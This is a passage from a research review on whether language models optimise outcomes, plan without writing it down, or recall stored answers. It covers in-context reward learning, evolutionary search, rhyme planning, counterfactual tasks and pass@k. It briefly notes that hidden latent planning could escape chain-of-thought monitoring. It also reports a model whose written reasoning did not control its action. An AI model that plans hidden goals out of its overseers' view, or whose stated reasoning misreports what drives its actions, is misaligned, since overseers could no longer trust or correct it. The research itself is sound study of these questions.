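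If the prompt contains rewards rather than examples of right answers, the model sees only how well it did, so it has to find better answers by trying different things. This is closer to optimising an outcome, because the feedback concerns the model's own choices.

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested this with classification tasks, such as sorting customers' questions to a bank into 77 categories. The model guessed a category, and a program marked the guess right or wrong without giving the correct category. Later prompts included earlier questions, guesses and feedback. On the bank task, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 6.2% to 72.2%, with no change to its weights.

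Accuracy barely improved when the feedback was missing or reversed, so seeing more questions was not enough. Models also improved when the category names were meaningless strings such as "label5", which prevented them from relying on what the names meant. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 did better, across a range from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

However, the method that worked best kept only correct guesses in the prompt. With the simplest method, which included every guess and its feedback, the models did not learn effectively. Monea and colleagues conclude that the models had difficulty learning from mistakes when they could not reason in writing. The program that removed the mistakes was therefore doing part of the optimisation. The model still had to produce the correct guesses, but learning from them was close to ordinary learning from examples.

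Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models all their earlier attempts, including the bad ones, along with numerical scores. In one task, the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 played and scored its own steps from 0 to 3 by how likely they seemed to lead to 24. It was prompted alternately for an answer unlike any earlier one and for the best answer based on the highest-scoring attempts.

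GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once in 50 attempts. It solved 49% when it made independent attempts and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer, and 47% when it criticised and revised its own answers in words.

The scores contributed to this improvement, since performance fell when Song and colleagues set every score to zero or asked only for new answers without providing scores. In another test, a model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Its abstracts kept getting closer to the real ones over 200 rounds, while other methods soon stopped improving. The model could not have recalled these abstracts, so it must have used the scores to find out what they contained.

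The advantage was less consistent in mathematics. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 46.7% of problems from the AIME competition using scores and 43.3% using written self-criticism. With extended reasoning, self-criticism did slightly better, at 83.3% compared with 80% for scores.

Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, which are units within each layer that compute separate attention scores. In 597 of 2,048 heads, attention to an earlier response was correlated with that response's reward, while chance alone would produce about 100 such heads. Some attended more to successes and others to failures. The researchers did not disable any of these heads, so the result shows that information about reward reaches them but not how the model uses it.

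In these experiments, a model's choices changed with the results of its earlier ones. This tracking is stronger evidence of outcome optimisation than fitting a line. It does not show that the model has an objective of its own, because the prompt supplied the score and instructed the model to use it. It also does not show which method the model used, because the score would rise whether the model predicted how each possible answer would score and chose the best, or followed a stored habit of imitating high-scoring answers and making small changes. A stronger test would be to change the scoring rule halfway through without announcing it, for example by rewarding 23 instead of 24, and measure how soon the model's answers changed.

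### Language models inside a search program

Developers can also put a language model inside a program that does the searching, an arrangement Christiano called an outer loop. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models in a program based on evolution. The program keeps a pool of candidate solutions and picks "parents" from the best fifth, favouring those with higher scores. The language model uses these parents to write new candidates. The program then scores the new candidates, adds them to the pool and discards the worst.

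Each run lasted 30 generations, with ten new candidates per generation. The eight tasks included finding a short route through 60 cities, writing better prompts for another model, finding equations that fit data, and designing rules for packing items into bins. All models started each task from the same pool, so differences between them came from the candidates they wrote.

Models that were better at solving a task directly usually did better in the search, but this explained only part of the difference between models' results. How often a model improved on the best solution so far explained about twice as much. Successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one type of solution. Less successful ones kept moving between very different solutions and made occasional large gains, followed by long periods without progress. On the 60-city task, Gemini 1.5 Pro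 and Mistral-7B were about equally good at finding a route directly, but in the search Gemini kept refining its routes while Mistral kept producing new ones that were no shorter.

Producing more novel solutions did not predict a better final result. Within a generation, novelty made improvement more likely only when the candidates were already similar.

Part of the main finding is close to true by definition, because a run that improves often will usually end with a high score. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues paired models that were about equally good at solving a task directly but differed in how reliably they improved on the parent candidates. As the weaker refiner wrote a larger share of the candidates, results on the route and packing tasks steadily got worse. The effect on prompt-writing was smaller and less consistent. Swapping models also changes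 more than their ability to refine, as the researchers acknowledge. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, so it does not show how well current models refine candidates.

The combined system clearly optimises an outcome, since it measures results and keeps the better ones, but the language model inside it does not have to. For example, a model that had learned to reverse a section of a route wherever two roads cross would often produce a shorter route, and the program would measure each result and discard the routes that were not shorter.

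## Do language models plan ahead without writing it down, and does this grow with scale?

A language model could plan without writing the plan down, by settling on a later word inside its forward passes and then choosing the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls this *latent planning*. It matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, and they could miss a model that plans towards a hidden goal without writing. The chess network's look-ahead and the Sokoban agent's routes show that networks can learn to do something similar, but each of those networks learned a single game.

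### Why a readable future word is not a plan

Researchers can often predict a model's later words by applying a probe to its current activity, but this is weak evidence of planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict the number several steps ahead, even though the model only has to add two each time. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

Hanna and Ameisen therefore require an internal representation of a later word or concept to meet two conditions:

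- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept, somewhere beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

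An earlier study by Dong and colleagues treated successful probing as evidence of planning, so Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of its tests. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the model's activity at that token with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the story switched to the second animal less than 10% of the time. The words before the animal were also generic, as in one model's "a small, curious fox", and could have described many other animals.

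### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyming couplets are a better test, because the last word of the second line has to both rhyme and make sense. A model could write most of the line freely and look for a rhyme at the end. Researchers at Anthropic expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this, and set out to show that it did not plan (*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

The full study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), broke the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to stand for one concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Later in the second line, the rabbit features strengthened features for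 comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme changed too, since "habit" doesn't need the comparison. When they added the concept "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also added "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the added word 70% of the time. In one poem, after a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, the model originally wrote about a peaceful night. With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

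The 70% figure measures forward planning. The evidence for backward planning consists of individual examples, though they are persuasive. In these examples, changing the planned word also changes the words leading up to it. The interventions do not show that the model compared several complete lines and chose the best.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest task, a model continues a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" without some information about the noun that will follow.

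Of the 458 descriptions in the test, 353 called for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time without planning. The researchers therefore measured *recall* separately for each article. Recall is the share of descriptions calling for an article where the model chose that article.

| Model size | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters | Above 80% | 0% |
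| 4 and 8 billion | Above 80% | In between, rising with size |
| 14 billion | Above 80% | Above 80% |

Given the right article, even the small models often produced the intended noun, so their failures did not come simply from not knowing the nouns. A second task shows this more clearly. After reading that there were 5 dogs and that 4 of them left, a model has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". Small models could work out the number but chose the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

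The researchers used *transcoders* to find out what the larger models were doing. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP, a block that processes each token's list of numbers separately. The numbers inside this block are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce the block's output from its input through a much longer list of numbers. Only a few entries in this list, called features, are active at once. The Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

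To switch a feature off, the researchers set its entry to zero and add the resulting change to the block's real output:

Δ = *W*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z* is the original list of features, *z*′ is the edited list, and *W* is the matrix that turns features back into the block's output.

Hanna and Ameisen traced how features influence one another and found that "accountant" features were active at the word "is", before the article, and strengthened features that promote "an". Switching off the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely when the models had been right, and multiplying their activity by five made it much more likely when the models had been wrong. Multiplying the activity of randomly chosen features did not help. The interventions also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which apparently had an early form of the same mechanism. Far fewer planning features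 were active when those models failed than when they succeeded.

The "accountant" features raised the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than directly as a stored association. When the researchers changed the planning features while holding all the others fixed, the effects became much weaker. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where the models used a similar mechanism.

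The interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a". The models seem to use "a" by default and rely on the planned noun mainly when it calls for the rarer "an", so the choice of article reflects both a stored habit and a small amount of planning.

### Looking for the rhyme at the end of the line

The noun in "an accountant" is only two or slightly more tokens away. To test planning over a whole line, Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with an exact rhyme and about 80% with at least a matching vowel.

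The model mostly rhymed without planning the second line. Features for the sound of the rhyme were active at the end of the first line, but the model showed little sign of using them when it began the second. Near the end of the second line, other features indicated that the line was about to finish. These directed attention back to the end of the first line, which retrieved the sound in time for the model to choose a rhyming word. Anthropic's researchers had expected to find something close to this in Haiku.

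The researchers then suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The two largest models adopted the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they partly met the first condition. The words in the middle of the second line also changed more than they did under ordinary random sampling.

But the new words did not prepare for the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, and had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model was about equally likely to reach that rhyme from either line. If it had been working backwards from the rhyme, the new rhyme should have been easier to reach from the altered line.

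The researchers did find signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote phrases that suited the target word, such as "a recurring dream" for "dream". This happened more in larger models, but even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of outputs were coherent, contained the target word and had earlier words adapted to it.

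### Many small mechanisms

A model may plan in one kind of sentence but fail to plan in a very similar one. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models Spanish descriptions of nouns and had them choose between *el* and *la*. Recall of *la* improved with size but never exceeded 60%, and altering the few planning features they could find had little effect. Results were better in Chinese, which the Qwen models handle well. Chinese uses different counting words for different kinds of noun, and in ten test sentences, replacing one planned noun's features with another's produced the second noun's counting word 20% of the time in the smallest model and up to 52% in larger ones.

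They conclude that these models learn a separate planning mechanism for each task. In each one, features for a later word activate features for the words before it. A model learns the mechanism for "an" because that choice comes up often and affects its loss. It may never learn the one for couplets, which are rarer and harder, if it lacks the capacity for both. Larger models have room for more of these mechanisms.

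The model's choice of "an" depends on a later word it predicts, such as "accountant", but the model appears to reuse a method it learned in training for this familiar type of sentence. Choosing "an" correctly before "accountant" is therefore little evidence that the model could plan in a situation unlike any in its training.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion about rhymes. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, using a method that needs no transcoders. For example, they averaged a model's activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often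 as they normally rhymed.

To test backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the models had no reason to rhyme, but every model still chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. When given lines steered towards a new rhyme, the models chose that rhyme about as often. For example, Gemma 2 9B originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The effect was stronger in larger models.

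The two studies may disagree because their tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt and kept steering, so a model could find the rhyme at the last moment from either version of the second line. Their test could therefore miss a modest amount of preparation. Maar and colleagues removed that help, but their test could count the effect of a shared theme as planning. Lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to share themes as well as a sound. If the average difference included the theme, the model might write about golden things and then end on "light" because it fit, without having planned the rhyme.

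Intervening at the line break gives better evidence of planning than intervening at the last word of the first line. Changing a model's activity at that word has much the same effect as changing the word itself, so a model that looks back for a rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond in the same way as one that plans. An intervention at the line break can affect the rhyme only if the model has already moved information about the rhyme there.

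Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared these two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and in all three families the signal there was stronger in the largest model than in the smallest. The researchers then copied activity from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another, and measured how often the model switched to the copied rhyme. The results for the largest models, with Gemma-3-12B for comparison, were:

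| Model | Switches when copying at the last word | Switches when copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Around the 30th of its 62 layers, control of the rhyme shifted from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads carried most of the information. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large, showed no such transfer. Maar and colleagues also found an effect at the line break in Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model represents the rhyme this way.

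Ma and Rui used only five pairs of couplets for the copying tests, and they measured the final rhyme rather than the words before it. Their results are about where forward planning happens and don't establish whether Gemma-3-27B composes its line to suit the rhyme.

### Preparing for later tokens, deliberately or by accident

It may seem odd that next-token training would produce any preparation for later tokens. The explanation lies in how attention shares information. When a model processes token *i*, it stores results that later positions can read. If ℓ*ᵢ* is the prediction loss at position *i*, the training signal for the computation there is

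∇*ᵢ*ℓ*ᵢ* + Σ ∇*ᵢ*ℓ*ⱼ*, summed over later positions *j*

The first term rewards computation that helps predict the next token. The second rewards computation at *i* that helps with later predictions.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a model's computation at one position could help it predict later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something that is useless for the next token but useful later. With *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help later too. To separate the two, the researchers trained "myopic" models without using errors on later tokens to adjust the computation at earlier positions, much as MONA removes later rewards.

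Pre-caching means computing an intermediate result while reading a text and using it later in the same text. It differs from a cached behaviour, which is stored in the weights and persists across conversations. A pre-cached result could contribute to either a plan or a cached behaviour.

Wu and colleagues first built an artificial task in which pre-caching helps. The model sometimes had to add up the sines of multiples of the previous ten inputs. It could compute one sine at each position and add them later, or compute all ten at once when it needed them. In one version, ordinary training reduced the loss to 0.003, while the myopic model's loss was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

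On ordinary text, myopic training did only slightly worse than normal training. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.40 with myopic training and 3.28 with normal training. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In the Pythia models, the gap between normal and myopic training widened with size, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already had normal training, so they are less direct evidence than training from scratch would be.

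*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position also happens at others where it has no immediate use. In very small models trained on children's stories, Rofin and colleagues found that myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger gap than in GPT-2, although the models still learned basic grammar. In Gemma 2 2B, they found that features that influence later tokens more than the next one contributed less than other features to predicting words up to five tokens ahead. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

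This result is compatible with latent planning. An "accountant" feature helps the model predict "an", the next token, so training can reinforce it without any pre-caching. Breadcrumbs explain Haiku's "rabbit" features less naturally, because representing "rabbit" at the line break seems to help little in predicting the next word, "His". How far ahead a model computes also depends on the task it is learning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar mainly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths prepared for tokens much further ahead, even with ordinary next-token training.

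### Would reinforcement learning increase planning?

During pre-training, failing to plan adds only a little to a model's loss. Suppose the model gives "an" a probability of 0.2 in the sentence about financial records. Its loss at that token is 1.61, but the training text then supplies "an" anyway, and the model can go on to predict "accountant" as if it had written "an" itself. This is called *teacher forcing*. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes "a" has to continue from there, so it must either make a grammatical mistake or find another noun, which may reduce its reward.

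Hanna and Ameisen therefore hypothesise that models trained on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan, but none of the experiments here isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from comparing pre-trained models with versions trained further to follow instructions, and it is mixed. Maar and colleagues found more planning of rhymes in the instruction-trained versions. Hanna and Ameisen found that these versions did much better on "is" and "are" but slightly worse on the articles "a" and "an". They attribute the difference to what the models were trained on, since instruction training includes a lot of mathematics and pre-training text contains many articles.

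All these models are far less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku both date from 2024, and Haiku was one of Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models even then. Hanna and Ameisen could not study more complicated planning because Qwen-3 14B and the smaller models struggle with tasks that require it. They found that planning increases with model size up to 14 billion parameters, but their measurements don't establish how far ahead a frontier model plans. Nobody has released most of the transcoders needed to apply the same method to larger open models.

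## When is a model's problem-solving recall, and when is it search?

Researchers can't yet trace plans inside the strongest models, but they can test any model from the outside. They can change a familiar problem so that a stored answer is wrong but the method for solving it stays the same. A model that recalls the answer will then fail, while one that works it out should do about as well as before.

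### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, applied this idea to 11 tasks. One was addition in base 9, where a column carries at 9 instead of 10, so 34 + 28 is 63 rather than 62. Adding column by column and carrying works in both bases, but a model that recalls the stored sum would answer 62 in either. Other tasks included running programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

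A model can also fail because it has misunderstood the new rule. The researchers checked for this with much easier questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

GPT-4 and three other models of the time did consistently worse under the altered rules, and in arithmetic some fell from near-perfect scores to almost zero. The pattern of errors also suggests that the models relied on stored knowledge. They did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, probably because 8 and 16 are more common in text about computing. As the numbers got longer, GPT-4's accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases.

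Wu and colleagues found that models mostly did better than chance on altered versions of ordinary tasks, and that models that were better at the ordinary tasks were usually better at the altered ones. They therefore describe reasoning and reciting as a continuum. They also concede that some altered tasks may be harder, since base 11 uses one more digit than base 10.

Later reasoning models handle some changed conditions well. According to *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a stated change. They scored less than half when they had to infer a hidden condition from the program's earlier output before working out what would have happened with a different input.

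### Planning puzzles with the names removed

A Blocksworld puzzle gives a starting arrangement of blocks and a target arrangement, and the solver must list moves that turn the first into the second. Researchers can rename every action and relation without changing the puzzle. A conventional planning program solves the renamed puzzle just as well, because it uses only the formal rules.

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 600 small puzzles, each given once with familiar names and once with new ones. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% with the familiar names, and none reached 5% with the new ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) took this drop as evidence that the models were retrieving approximate matches from memory. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% with the familiar names, 52.8% with the new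 names and 37.3% with random strings as names. It solved only 23.6% of larger puzzles that used the familiar names and needed at least 20 moves.

These results are now history. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new tasks in eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They compared the models with Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition:

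| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles despite the random names. For example, it identified Sokoban from the grid and the pushing of boxes. It could then have recalled a method, but it lost seven tasks across these four puzzles and seven across the four it never recognised. Recalling known puzzles therefore explains little of its success.

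A model may still be using a stored method when it solves a renamed puzzle. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the target from the bottom up. This method always works, so a model that knows the method doesn't need to compare plans. The language models did best on puzzles with such repetitive solutions. Sokoban has no equally simple method, because a careless push can make a level impossible. Gemini solved 14 of 45 renamed Sokoban levels, while the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

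### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) applied the same approach to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

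A second test added irrelevant details to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. The reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65% on problems like this, and even o1-preview's accuracy fell significantly. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to subtract in response to such remarks because similar remarks in their training data required it.

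Retesting has weakened the evidence from changed numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in performance in only eight. The new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. One model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the new versions when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its difficulty was with calculation rather than with understanding the problem. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant details.

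Newer models are also harder to distract. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older GPT-4o-mini on the same 100 problems, and only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when distracting text surrounded the problem. SimpleBench is a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday puzzles. Its makers have crossed out their statement that people outperform every tested model. Their nine human participants averaged 83.7%, and the crossed-out statement listed Claude Fable at 81.9%.

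Some surface changes still reduce accuracy. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that one kind of typing error lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on GSM8K from 97% to 82%. Across four tasks, errors that imitate mistyping on a keyboard lowered its accuracy by about 9 percentage points in standard mode and 15 in thinking mode. Extra reasoning evidently did not make up for the errors. But a typing error can remove information needed to solve the problem, so this tests recall less directly than changing a number does.

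### Consistency on easy questions

Researchers at Google have since tested whether current models answer simple questions correctly every time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

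Repeated attempts can be scored generously or strictly. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then over *k* attempts

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the chance of at least one success

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*, the chance of succeeding every time

With *p* = 0.97 and *k* = 4, pass@*k* is almost 100% and pass^*k* is 89%.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They all reached 100% on the generous score for whole families, but averaged 86% on the strict score, which requires consistent success across variations and repeated tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 8 to 80 points.

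Occasional random slips would produce a fall from about 97% to 86%, so the fall does not show that a model has memorised one version of a question. To show recall, the errors would have to occur repeatedly on the variations that differ most from familiar material. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A model that misreads a picture will answer wrongly however well it reasons. The test overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. It does show that a model can have an ability and still not use it reliably.

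### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Altered problems show that a model depends on something stored, but not what is stored. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) looked inside language models as they did short sums without written working. The models combined many partial rules, each stored in individual neurons, rather than using a general procedure, such as adding columns and carrying, or a table of memorised sums. Each rule makes certain results more likely, such as those in a given range or with a given pattern of digits. For example, one neuron responds to results from 4 to 6 and most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05".

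A simplified example shows how such rules can produce an exact answer. For 47 + 38, one rule adds 2 to the score of every number from 80 to 89, and another adds 2 for every number ending in 5. Only 85 gets both, so it scores highest. Neither rule gives the answer alone, and the model doesn't need to have memorised the sum.

This finding supports the view that the model executes cached behaviours. Training stored the rules, the numbers in the prompt trigger them, and the model does not propose an answer and test it. But a cached behaviour can be much more flexible than a cached answer, because a modest number of rules covers many sums. Such rules would also produce the kind of failures seen on the altered problems. A rule about last digits in base 10 gives the wrong digit in base 9, and rules that training tuned on small numbers may not fit larger ones.

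Arithmetic is weaker evidence of how models choose actions, because carrying is a general algorithm but not a search. Someone who adds two numbers does not compare the consequences of different answers.

### How stored steps can add up to a search

A model that writes out its reasoning can search even if every step is a habit. Suppose it has to pay exactly 6 with as few coins as possible, and the coins are worth 4, 3 and 1. It has learned to take the largest coin that fits, to count the coins when it reaches the total, and to go back and try the next coin down if a better answer might exist. Its chain of thought could run as follows:

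1. Take 4, which leaves 2. Take 1 and then 1. That makes three coins.
2. Go back to the first choice and take 3 instead, which leaves 3.
3. Take another 3. That makes two coins, which is better than three.
4. No single coin is worth 6, so stop and answer 3 + 3.

If the shop stops accepting coins worth 3, the same habits produce 4 + 1 + 1. The answer changes because the available results have changed, so the procedure as a whole optimises an outcome, although each step is a cached behaviour. A model with only the first habit would answer 4 + 1 + 1 in both cases.

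A model can search when it reasons in writing because the text records which options it has tried and which answer is best so far. Each forward pass then only has to make a small step. *Think Fast* (2026) found that without written reasoning, the best models can reliably follow a chain of only five or six look-ups.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen the habits that make up a search. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, began to check its work and try alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning for the renamed puzzles, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. We would expect a model to reason for longer when it recognises less of a problem, but length alone does not show that the extra text contains a search.

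### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or make them more reliable?

If reinforcement learning teaches models to search, it should let them solve problems they could not solve before. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that it generally had not done so. They used pass@*k* to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

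Researchers do not know *p* in practice, so they estimate pass@*k* from samples. If a model makes *n* attempts at a problem and *c* are right, the estimate is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices with no right answer. With 10 attempts, two of them right, and *k* = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Researchers then average the estimates over problems.

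The trained models did better when *k* was small, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when *k* was large. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Success rate on problem 1 | Success rate on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

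Training has made the model far more reliable on the first problem, but the model has lost a rare solution to the second. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities stayed within those of the original models. They suggested that the training methods may explore too little, or that models may need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain new experience.

On this account, reinforcement learning does the searching during training, so less is needed when the model is used. Before this training, a developer could find the answer by sampling 100 attempts and checking each one. Afterwards, the model often produces it on the first attempt.

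However, a high pass@*k* can exaggerate what the original model could do. If answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. A right answer among 1,000 attempts is also of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that training can take a model beyond its original abilities if developers use a curriculum, meaning they choose the order of the problems, usually from easier to harder. Suppose a hard problem requires two skills, and the model manages each 1% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning too few successes to strengthen. If training on easier problems first raises the success rate for each skill to 90%, the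 model will solve the hard problem 81% of the time.

Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition, because the original model already had a tiny chance of success. But even with 256 attempts, it would have solved the problem only 2.5% of the time, so in practice the training made a new solution attainable. The two papers are therefore compatible. Yue and colleagues' result applies to the training methods they tested and does not establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

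### Working out the right choice and making another

A model can also work out what to do but act on habit instead. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 presses on a set of buttons with different average rewards. Doing well requires trying every button often enough to find the best one.

One standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. A common version of the bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of presses of that button. Suppose red has given an average reward of 0.5 over ten presses and blue has given 0.3 on its only press. Red scores 0.5 + 0.69 = 1.19 and blue scores 0.3 + 2.19 = 2.49, so a player following UCB presses blue next.

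The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet in 64% of the cases where the calculation was right, the model still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. In those cases the written calculation did not control the action, so the reasoning was unfaithful. Similarly, the chess network Leela had found a winning move, but its tendency towards safe play overrode it.

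Smaller models such as Gemma 2 2B mostly repeated whichever button appeared most often in the prompt, even if its rewards were low. Reinforcement learning reduced this habit in Gemma 2 2B and increased the share of buttons it tried by about 12 percentage points. A bonus for trying new buttons during training increased exploration further. Fine-tuning on examples from the UCB algorithm brought the model's results close to the algorithm's, so imitation also taught it to explore.

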